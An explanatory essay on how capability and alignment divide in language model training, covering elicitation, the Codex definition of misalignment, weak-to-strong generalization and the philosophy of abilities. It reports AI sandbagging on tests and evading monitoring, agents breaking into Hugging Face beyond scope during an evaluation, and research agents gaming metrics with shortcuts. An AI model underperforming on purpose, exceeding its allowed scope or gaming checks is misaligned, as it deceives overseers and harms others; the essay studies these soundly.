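# Capabilities and Alignment in Language Model Training: Where They Divide and Why the Boundary Is Unclear

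## How a language model is trained, and the usual division of labour

Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, distinguish between capability and alignment. Capability is what a model can do, such as multiply numbers, write working code or name the capital of Peru. Alignment is whether the model does what its users and developers want. A model can easily have one without the other. When it gives a wrong answer, it may have been unable to produce the right one, or it may have been able to but given a different one. Developers build both properties into a model over several stages of training, and the standard account assigns each property to a different stage.

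### Pretraining and the base model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps can extend a single line to a whole page.

In pretraining, developers feed the model real text and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is one bit when p = 1/2 and ten bits when p = 1/1024, and training reduces the total. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, from web pages,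 books, code and other documents. The resulting model is called a base model.

Nothing in that penalty favours answering questions. If someone types "What is 17 × 24?" into a base model, it may well continue with "What is 18 × 24?" and "What is 19 × 24?" instead of answering 408, because a lot of text that looks like this comes from exercise sheets, where one question follows another. The continuation is a good prediction of a worksheet but useless as a reply. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the same explanation for this behaviour, which appeared early in commercial use. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old.

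Base models can also answer a question and then keep writing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to name the governor of Florida and add half-relevant notes on gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with post-training also named Bush, gave his terms of office, and stopped.

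Many developers now add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the complete pipeline for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and mid-training on 100 billion more, chosen for mathematics, code and question answering. The team included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for later training. A base model from such a pipeline has seen many questions followed by answers, so it is less likely to continue a question with more questions, as if completing a worksheet.

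### Post-training

Post-training covers everything after that, and its three main methods differ in what they take in.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the tokens of the response count towards it. For the arithmetic question, the pair would be the question and "408". After training on thousands of pairs covering many subjects, the model assigns high probability to an answer whenever the preceding text looks like a user's question.

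This change may need little information. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes fine-tuning the base model Llama-2-7B on responses alone, without the instructions. The resulting model won 43.3% of head-to-head comparisons with a conventionally tuned version, where 50% would be a draw. The untuned base model won 2.4%. Since this training never paired responses with instructions, the model must have learned most of that connection in pretraining. However, win rates measure which response a judge prefers, so the experiment is better evidence about behaving like an assistant than about skills such as multiplication.

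In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r such that the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is about 73% when A scores one point higher. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the starting model's. A larger β makes the penalty stricter.

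RLHF suits qualities that are easy to judge and hard to define, such as tone or clarity. But the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Raters might prefer "408" with a line of working to a bare "408", but they might also prefer neat working that ends in the wrong answer, 418, if they don't check it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output. It is used for problems with known answers and for code that can be tested. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24 and two reach the correct answer, 408. The program gives those two a reward of 1 and the rest 0. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward, which leaves 0.75 for the correct attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. After some rescaling, the update makes the correct attempts more likely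 and the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight attempts fail, no reward arrives and there is nothing to reinforce. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning therefore cannot improve a base model that never reaches a correct answer. A base model that only ever adds questions to the worksheet would not improve, even if it could multiply correctly.

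### Prompting and sampling

The prompt, the text that the model receives, can also affect a score without any change to the model's parameters. In few-shot prompting, a tester puts solved problems before the question, such as 12 × 11 = 132 and 15 × 13 = 195. The most likely continuation is then a number, and the base model will probably supply one. A template has a similar effect by wrapping the question in fixed wording, such as a description of an assistant who solves what a user asks.

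The effect can be enormous. Liu and colleagues gave one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, the same set of 500 competition problems under four prompts:

| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Template describing a user and an assistant | 0.0% |
| Template from the Qwen-Math developers | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% |
| The bare question | 69.0% |

Anyone who had tried only the assistant template would have concluded that the model knew no mathematics. The bare question did best, which is a little odd because that prompt is the most likely to produce a worksheet. The researchers suspect that Alibaba had included question-and-answer text in pretraining.

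Test results also depend on sampling, the way software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Random sampling sometimes picks less likely ones, and does so more often when a setting called the temperature is higher, so the same question can get different answers. Testers often draw several answers and report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k answers solves. If a model gets 17 × 24 right in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting it right at least once in 20 attempts. Whether the model counts as able to do this multiplication therefore depends a good deal on how many attempts the tester allows.

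### The usual story

In the standard account, a model gets its capabilities from pretraining and its alignment from post-training. For example, it learns to multiply from trillions of tokens of text, and post-training then gets it to answer a multiplication question with the product rather than with another question.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) is an early and clear statement of this division of labour. It introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. OpenAI called GPT-3 unaligned with its users because it had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user wanted. OpenAI suggested that the new training could be thought of as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach the model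 little. People preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have known more, but it gave people more of what they had asked for.

Lambert calls the idea that post-training brings out abilities the base model already has the elicitation view. A stronger version is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. In his textbook, he compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps all season while improving nearly everything around it. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides post-training. That gain does little to settle whether the view is right, because we would also expect scores to rise if post-training taught the model new abilities.

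OpenAI's argument from the budget is also weaker now. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, about 5% of what it had used to pretrain the underlying model. For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training took about 9 of 56 days, and the team later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on a smaller set of chips. Lambert now expects the elicitation view to hold only for light post-training. A bigger budget leaves more room for teaching but doesn't show that any took place. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists what reinforcement learning does to a model as an open question.

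Mid-training also blurs the division between pretraining and post-training. When Liu and colleagues gave base models bare questions, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which they described as a "nearly pure" base model, answered least often of the models they tried. The Qwen base models apparently already had some of what post-training is supposed to add.

### Three explanations of a low score

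Suppose a tester gives a model a hundred multiplication questions and marks every answer wrong. The model may be unable to multiply two-digit numbers. It may be able to multiply but have written more questions because nothing in the prompt indicated that it should answer them. Or it may be able to multiply and have received a clear request, but something steers it away from the right number. The fault may also lie elsewhere, such as in a marking program that fails to find the correct answer in a long response. One influential definition of misalignment is based on cases where the model has the ability to do a task and can identify what the user wants, but does something else.

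Changing the prompt is the obvious way to tell whether a model lacks an ability or just didn't recognise the request. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in list form, gave base models worked examples because, with a bare instruction, missing knowledge would look the same as a failure to understand the requested format. If adding solved examples raises a model's multiplication score from zero to eighty, the model could already multiply. If the score stays at zero, that is weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because another prompt might have worked.

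Deliberate underperformance on a test, called sandbagging, is harder to spot because a better prompt may not remove it. One clue on multiple-choice tests is a score well below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this clue from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to catch people who feign memory loss. With four options, a person who knows nothing gets about 25% right by guessing. A person who gets 5% right over a long test must know many of the answers to avoid them. The clue is less useful with language models. Small models told to do badly tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the correct option. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, a model that always picks the same letter scores about 25%, the same as guessing.

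There is evidence that larger models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in some circumstances. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid having capabilities removed, in pursuit of a long-term goal. The goals that testers wrote into the instructions strongly influenced this behaviour, so the finding shows that GPT-5 could sandbag but is little guide to how often it would in ordinary use. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

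A developer can also make a model perform below its ability. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that its model Claude Fable would silently perform worse if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days. Until then, an outside tester could have learned very little about the model's abilities from a low score on that kind of work.

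### Why a release decision depends on the explanation

Few people would hesitate to release a model because it can calculate 17 × 24. If the test question is instead about growing a dangerous pathogen, a low score is reassuring, provided the model scored low because it can't answer. The developer then needs to repeat the test after further training or when the model gets new tools, but the model doesn't yet have a dangerous ability that needs safeguards.

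If the model has the ability but the tester's prompts failed to bring it out, a user with a better prompt or a little money for fine-tuning may succeed after release. The developer therefore needs to filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, and limit access now. If the model is holding back, more tests of the same kind won't help much. Its scores on other dangerous subjects are also suspect, and the developer has to find a way around the underperformance before relying on any of them.

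The mistake is most serious with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that developers cannot recall such models and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. It also reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

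Developers also try to make the tests more demanding. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of its Claude Mythos Preview model when it checked biological tasks for sandbagging, since the ordinary model's refusals could lower its score. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting in use, which covers most conversations. It measured capability at the highest setting to get an upper bound. That bound applies only to the prompts and model version OpenAI tested, so a user who finds a better prompt or can fine-tune the model might exceed it.

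## Misalignment defined as a capability left unused

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a family of GPT models it had fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub. Codex could write a short program from a description, but the code sometimes looked right and gave wrong answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wanted to find faults that would persist, and might worsen, as models became more capable. They used the word "alignment" for one group of these faults.

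"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" informally defines a system as misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it. A system that fails because it lacks the ability is merely incompetent. The quotation marks are in the original, and most of the difficulties with the definition come from those two words.

### From trying to being able

The definition adapts one from 2018, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant. Suppose the assistant thinks their employer likes apples and buys some, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they were trying to get what the employer wanted. Learning more about the employer's tastes would make them a better assistant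 but no more aligned.

This keeps ability out of the definition, but it requires working out what an AI is trying to do. Christiano admitted that it was unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI. We can't just infer the motive from the training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people don't try to have as many children as possible.

Chen and colleagues had the same problem with Codex. They doubted that anyone could say how far such a model has intentions. If it was "trying" to do anything, it was trying to continue a file the way files on GitHub continue, which isn't the same as trying to help. If so, the model should follow confused code with more confused code, and insecure code with more insecure code, even when it could do better. To test this, they replaced the question about intentions with questions about ability.

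They consider a model capable of a task X if at least one of these holds:

- Someone can get the model to do X through prompting, through fine-tuning on "a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training", through model surgery (direct changes to the model's internals), or through some other technique that draws on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities".
- The model is capable of some other task Y, and we know that it needs to do X in order to do Y.

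A model passes by the first route if it answers 17 × 24 correctly after a few worked examples, and by the second if it gives the right area for a floor measuring 17 by 24 metres and has no way to get the area without multiplying.

A model is then intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and it is capable of both:

- (a) outputting A instead, and
- (b) distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

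These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the definition can be used to show that a model is misaligned, but not that it is aligned or that it lacks an ability.

### One request, four cases

Suppose a programmer is working on a file in which several functions stop one item too early. They start a new function and describe it as adding up the first n numbers in a list. The correct line is `sum(xs[:n])`, but the model writes `sum(xs[:n-1])`, which leaves out the nth number. Most users would prefer the correct line, but a teacher collecting faulty functions for a debugging exercise might want the faulty one.

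| (a) Can the model write the correct line? | (b) Can it tell the programmer from the teacher? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Intent misaligned |
| Yes | No | Able, but misreads what the user wants |
| No | Yes | Incompetent at the task |
| No | No | Incompetent at the task and at reading the request |

A model that can write the line but misreads the user may only need a clearer request. If it understands the request but can't write the line, it needs to learn more about programming. A model with neither ability would still misread the user after learning to program, and would write a line the user didn't want. A model with both abilities is the only one with nothing left to learn, so the developer has to change which ability it uses.

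"Capable" has the same broad meaning in (b) as in (a). A model meets (b) if a little fine-tuning could get it to distinguish programmers from teachers, even if it hadn't detected, while writing, that its user was a programmer. The definition therefore covers many models. For example, the base model that continues "What is 17 × 24?" with more exercises can produce 408 after worked examples, and a developer could very probably tune it to tell a user's question from a worksheet. By this definition, it is misaligned with anyone who wants an answer, even though it is doing exactly what pretraining rewarded.

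The definition also counts ordinary slips as misalignment. Because software picks tokens partly at random, a model might write the correct line in 95 of 100 attempts. In the other five, it was still capable of writing the correct line and of telling that the user wanted it, so it meets both conditions. The definition would also count Christiano's assistant as misaligned if a shopping list on the fridge had said "oranges", because the assistant could have worked out what the employer wanted but bought apples anyway. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in practice by comparing error rates across many tasks, so that random slips affect both sides of the comparison.

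Some recent cases fit the definition much more easily. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent that described the exploit as "outside intended scope" and then argued for continuing, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The agent could have stopped, and it had stated what its operators did not want, so no fine-tuning is needed to find out whether it could recognize unwanted behavior.

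### The buggy-prompt experiment

Codex produced no such commentary, so Chen and colleagues had to infer both abilities from its code. They used HumanEval, their collection of hand-written Python problems, each with a description and tests to check the solution. For each of 30 problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One problem is to list the planets whose orbits lie between those of two given planets. The buggy solution works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it only works when the planet nearer the sun is given first.

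They then gave Codex models of different sizes 158 problems under three conditions. Some prompts began with three other problems and correct solutions, some began with three other problems and buggy solutions, and some had no examples. In one version they also added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction to write correct code helped a little but left most of the gap. With no examples, the models also did significantly worse than with correct ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned, and they expected the problem to persist or get worse with more data, more parameters and longer training.

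The trend with size is the most worrying part of the result, since people usually hope that bigger models will have fewer faults, but some of it may be arithmetic. On ordinary prompts, the smallest Codex model solved 2% of HumanEval problems in one attempt and the largest solved 28.8%. A model that solves 2% can lose at most two percentage points. If bugs lowered every model's score by a third, the gap would grow from less than one point to almost ten, without the larger models being any more likely to copy bugs. The trend therefore isn't clear evidence that imitation gets stronger with size, though it still matters because users of the larger model would lose more working code.

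### Did Codex meet the two conditions?

The evidence for (a) is that the models wrote better code after correct examples. Those examples solved other problems, so they couldn't have given away the answer. This shows that the models could solve the problem in one context, but not quite that they could have solved it with three buggy functions in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues think the most important objection is probably that the buggy prompts might be so unlike the training data that the model can't write good code when given them, which would make the low score a failure of robustness. They think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, in programs that often run without raising an error.

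That is a reasonable answer, but there are more direct checks. One is to fine-tune the model briefly on buggy prompts followed by correct solutions, then test it on kinds of bugs absent from the training data. If its score quickly rises to the level it reaches after correct examples, the model could already write correct code despite the buggy context. Another is to prompt the model with correct but peculiar code, such as code with strange variable names. If that lowers the score as much as the bugs do, the strangeness of the prompt probably explains the drop.

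The evidence for (b) is weaker. Chen and colleagues assume that someone could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction to write correct code, and they infer that it can distinguish users who want correct code from users who don't. The assumption is almost certainly true, but the instruction was a fixed comment that a one-line text search could also detect, and detecting it takes much less than recognising what a user wants. If the fine-tuning teaches the model to connect the comment with what the user wants, we could just as well say that it taught the model the distinction. The small improvement after the instruction is better evidence, because it required no further training.

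The conclusion is probably still right. Given how OpenAI trained Codex, we would expect it to match the quality of the code it was continuing, and it did. But the experiment is better evidence for that prediction than for the claim that the model met both conditions.

### What counts as bringing out an ability

The definition depends heavily on the phrases "much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training" and "rather than adding new capabilities", which Chen and colleagues don't define. They say in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties", but don't discuss them.

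The definition has to restrict the technique, because otherwise every model would be capable of almost everything. If a prompt contains the answer, any model that can copy text will produce it. Surgery could replace all of a model's parameters with those of a better model of the same design. Fine-tuning on enough data is just more pretraining. The phrase "rather than adding new capabilities" excludes all of these, but only for a reader who can already tell a new capability from a latent one, which is the distinction the definition was supposed to explain. Philosophers have had similar trouble defining what it means for a person to have an ability they aren't using.

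"Much smaller" could mean a tenth of the pretraining data or a millionth, so the limit on data is vague even though it seems more objective. A small amount of data can also teach a model something new. A single sentence can tell it who won an election held after its pretraining ended, while ten thousand questions with answers may teach it little except to answer questions. For this reason, some researchers now try to measure how many bits of information a model takes in, rather than the number of examples.

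OpenAI's own work on Codex shows how hard it is to apply the two phrases. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the HumanEval problems before OpenAI trained it on 100 billion tokens of code, and 28.8% of them afterward. Few people would call this bringing out a latent ability. Chen and colleagues had expected the earlier training on ordinary text to improve the final result, but it only made the models learn faster. If a model without that earlier training ends up just as good, the code data must have been enough to teach the skill.

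They then fine-tuned Codex on roughly 50,000 problems with correct solutions, using less than 10 billion tokens. The new model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, up from 28.8%. Whether this was a gain in capability or in alignment is far less obvious. They had let Codex attempt each training problem 100 times and removed those it never solved. Codex could therefore already solve the remaining problems at least occasionally, which suggests that the training made existing abilities more reliable.

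The results with many attempts could instead reflect new ability. Averaged over models of different sizes, the gain was 6.5 percentage points with one attempt per problem and 15.1 points with 100, and Codex-S solved problems that Codex had missed in 100 attempts. But a modest improvement in reliability can also make many problems look newly solvable. If the chance of success in a single attempt rises from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from 39% to 63%. The definition doesn't settle whether Codex was already capable of what Codex-S did.

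### Weak-to-strong generalization

Two years later, OpenAI built a research programme on the same distinction. The company wanted to know how people could supervise models that are better than they are at a task. A person who can't follow a million lines of code can't reliably say whether the code is safe, so they can't provide good training examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) argued that this may matter less than it seems, because a model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to bring out what the model already knows, not teach it anything new.

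They tested this with a small model in the place of the human. First they fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label a new set of examples, with many mistakes. Then they fine-tuned a much larger base model on those flawed labels. Finally, for comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and called its score the ceiling. The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

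PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. This is a striking result, because the training data contained the wrong answer wherever the supervisor had made a mistake. If the student gets similar cases right, it can't have copied the right answers from its supervisor. The size of the effect varied a lot between tasks:

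| Task | Gap recovered with simple fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The language results improved when Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery on language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied some of their supervisors' errors, though larger students copied fewer. On these tasks, at least, much of the relevant knowledge seems to have been in the model already. With five worked examples in the prompt,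 the largest models also did about as well on many of the language tasks as they did after fine-tuning.

The ceiling has the same problem as Codex-S. Burns and colleagues say it should intuitively correspond to everything the strong model knows, but they find it by fine-tuning on correct labels, and some of those labels may teach the model things it didn't know. A low PGR could then mean either that the weak supervisor failed to bring out an ability or that there was less ability to bring out than the ceiling suggests. They also warn that their setup may be too easy, because the pretraining data contained a lot of human-level work on these tasks, whereas a future model's superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out.

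#### Later results

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied when the effect appears. They tested hundreds of versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, saved during pretraining. Only the later versions outdid their supervisors, after a fairly abrupt transition.

Their mathematical model gives a possible reason. The correct answer depends on one direction in a space of d dimensions. A model with random parameters points almost at right angles to this direction and makes essentially no progress when trained on a number of examples proportional to d, even if all the labels are correct. Pretraining turns the model towards the correct direction. Training then pulls it closer with a strength of at least μr², where r is its remaining distance from the truth and μ depends on the shape of the problem. The supervisor's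 errors push against this with a strength of at most φr, so the pull is stronger as long as r is greater than φ/μ. A student can therefore improve on its supervisor for a while and then stall because of the supervisor's errors.

This supports the idea that weak labels bring out abilities that come from pretraining. It doesn't prove that the student had the finished ability before training on the weak labels, since good pretraining also helps a model learn new things faster. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge theoretical work in which students outperform their supervisors without pretraining, for instance because the training method smooths out errors in the labels.

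*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that does without the supervisor. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another. Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones for a test of truthfulness and a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which performed about as well as the human-supervised version.

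Such results may depend on convenient test data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder tests for methods of this type. In one, the model chose which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, after the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, picked at random. In another, it judged whether political statements were accurate. Most methods picked up whatever feature was most prominent in the model, so they often sorted the political statements by leaning rather than accuracy. No method was reliable. A model may well have the knowledge we want, but training can bring out other knowledge instead. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the type of data changes, simple weak-to-strong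 training often leaves the student worse than its supervisor.

The highest scores so far come from AI agents acting as researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on data about which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. But these experiments used small open models, and when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, they found no gain distinguishable from noise.

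Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the larger model's judgement properly, because they only asked it to choose between A and B in a single token. They may be right, but researchers could explain away any failure to bring out a latent ability by blaming the method.

Successes need checking too, because some of the agents scored well without using either the weak supervisor or any latent ability of the strong model. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the model to pick that. On a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against some tests. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Such shortcuts are a problem for the second route to capability in the Codex definition, which requires testers to know that a model must do X to do Y. A tester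 might have been wrongly confident that judging solutions requires some understanding of mathematics.

### Competing definitions of alignment

Many researchers use "alignment" in ways that don't depend on latent abilities. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, describe three competing meanings of the word.

The definition that Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability is the furthest from the Codex definition. Under it, an AI is aligned if it does what we want and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible, so inability counts as misalignment. If GPT-3 gives a wrong date for a battle, it is misaligned in this sense whether or not it has the right date stored. Jha and colleagues find this usage in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, which described models as not aligned with their users when their output was untruthful, toxic or unhelpful.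 OpenAI had published two quite different definitions within about a year.

Task Reliability is appealing because a tester can measure it without guessing at hidden abilities, and because a user whose program crashes has the same problem whatever the cause. But it doesn't distinguish a model that needs to learn something from one that needs to use what it has already learned.

Under the concept that Jha and colleagues call Takeover Avoidance, an AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Training a model to make fewer factual errors improves its alignment in the sense of Task Reliability, but someone worried about a takeover might object to the same training because it would make a system with bad aims more effective. The remaining concept, Social Judiciousness, concerns whether an AI creates or worsens harmful trends in society, such as polarisation. A recommendation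 system could do exactly what its developers want and still fail by this standard.

The Codex definition avoids some of these disputes by referring only to what the user would prefer, but the user's preference isn't always clear either. Großmann points out that an intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. The programmer with the off-by-one errors might even want the new function to have the same errors, because the rest of the program compensates for them. Testers need to decide what the user wants before they see the model's output, because if they decide afterward, they can describe nearly any failure as misalignment.

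#### The chess program

One objection to defining alignment by what users want is that alignment may then be no different from capability. Someone who writes a chess program wants it to win, so a change that helps it win more games seems to make it better aligned as well as more capable. The same is true of a language model that gives better answers because its developer used more computing power. Several techniques that researchers proposed for alignment, including RLHF, have also made models more useful.

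The usual reply is that alignment refers only to a system's aims. A weak chess program and a strong one both aim to win, so they are equally aligned with their programmer even though one plays better. Faster chips and better training algorithms improve what systems can do without determining what they try to do. The distinction matters most when the aims are bad. A highly competent system that doesn't care about people could be profitable as long as its owners keep it under control, but every gain in skill would make it more dangerous.

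I find this reply convincing for systems with identifiable aims, but it is harder to apply to a base model, the kind of system for which the Codex definition was introduced.

 

Suppose a language model was trained on many amateur chess games. Given a position from such a game, it may predict an amateur's blunder. Under the Codex definition, the model is misaligned with a user who wants the best move if it could find that move and could detect that the user wanted it. If it couldn't find the move, it is just bad at chess. The chess puzzle experiments of Burns and colleagues show how hard it can be to distinguish these cases. Large models did better when trained on correct moves than when trained on the moves of a very weak supervisor. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the correct moves brought out a skill the models already had or taught them to play better.

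## What it means to have a capability that does not show

To decide whether the chess models already had a skill before anyone trained them on correct moves, we need to know what it means to have an ability without using it. Philosophers have asked this about people since at least David Hume. Their best-known answer, the conditional analysis, is that a person can do X if and only if they would do X if they tried. This distinguishes someone who knows French but speaks only English all day from someone who never learned French, because only the first would succeed if they tried to speak it.

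The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two well-known problems with this analysis. Keith Lehrer imagined a person who can't bring themselves to choose a red sweet, perhaps because it looks like a drop of blood. They would easily pick one up if they chose to, so the analysis counts them as able to take one, though most of us would say they aren't. The second problem is that a good golfer can try an easy putt and miss, yet still be able to sink putts like that. One repair is to require success in a high enough proportion of the situations in which the person intends to do X, and the golfer meets that requirement.

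A language model that writes the correct line of code in 95 of 100 attempts is like the golfer. A model trained to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt makes it try is like the person with the sweets.

### What trying could mean for a model

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply the conditional analysis to language models without assuming that models have intentions. In their sense, a model is "trying" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. The model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

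They also propose a test of whether a model's output is directed at a task. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 408 to "What is 17 × 24?" If the tester replaces 24 with 25, the answer should change. If the tester asks for "the product of 17 and 24" instead, it should still be 408. A model told "Whatever I ask, answer 408" would fail because it would still answer 408 after the change to 25, which shows that its correct answer to the original question was a coincidence.

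A wrong answer can still count as an attempt. If a model answers a multiplication question with 398 however the tester words it, and gives a different answer when the numbers change, it has tried to multiply and failed. But if a base model follows the question with another one, such as "What is 18 × 24?", it is more likely extending a worksheet than trying to answer. Harding and Sharadin would discard that output rather than mark it wrong. The tester then calculates the success rate on the remaining outputs under several sets of conditions, and credits the model with the ability if the rate is high under any of them. If nearly every output is discarded, the few that remain are weak evidence.

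The test has trouble detecting sandbagging. A model that works out 408 and then subtracts ten gives an answer that depends on the numbers, not the wording, so it looks like an honest failure. Random sampling also complicates the test, because the answer may change even when the prompt doesn't, so the tester has to compare many answers to each version of the prompt. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour won't always settle which explanation is best and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

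### Whether fine-tuning makes a model try or changes it

Worked examples in a prompt can get a model to try a task it wasn't trying before, without changing its parameters. Fine-tuning does change them, and Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model because they see no difference in kind between tuning a model and training a new one that starts from its parameters. But if the tuning takes very little computing power compared with the original training, they count its success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

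The strength of that evidence depends on what the examples could have taught. Suppose a base model gets every multiplication question wrong, and we fine-tune it on a thousand history questions with answers. If it then multiplies correctly, it can't have learned how from the history questions, so it probably could multiply already and the training just got it to answer. If we had used a thousand multiplication problems instead, we couldn't tell whether the model had learned to multiply from them or already knew how.

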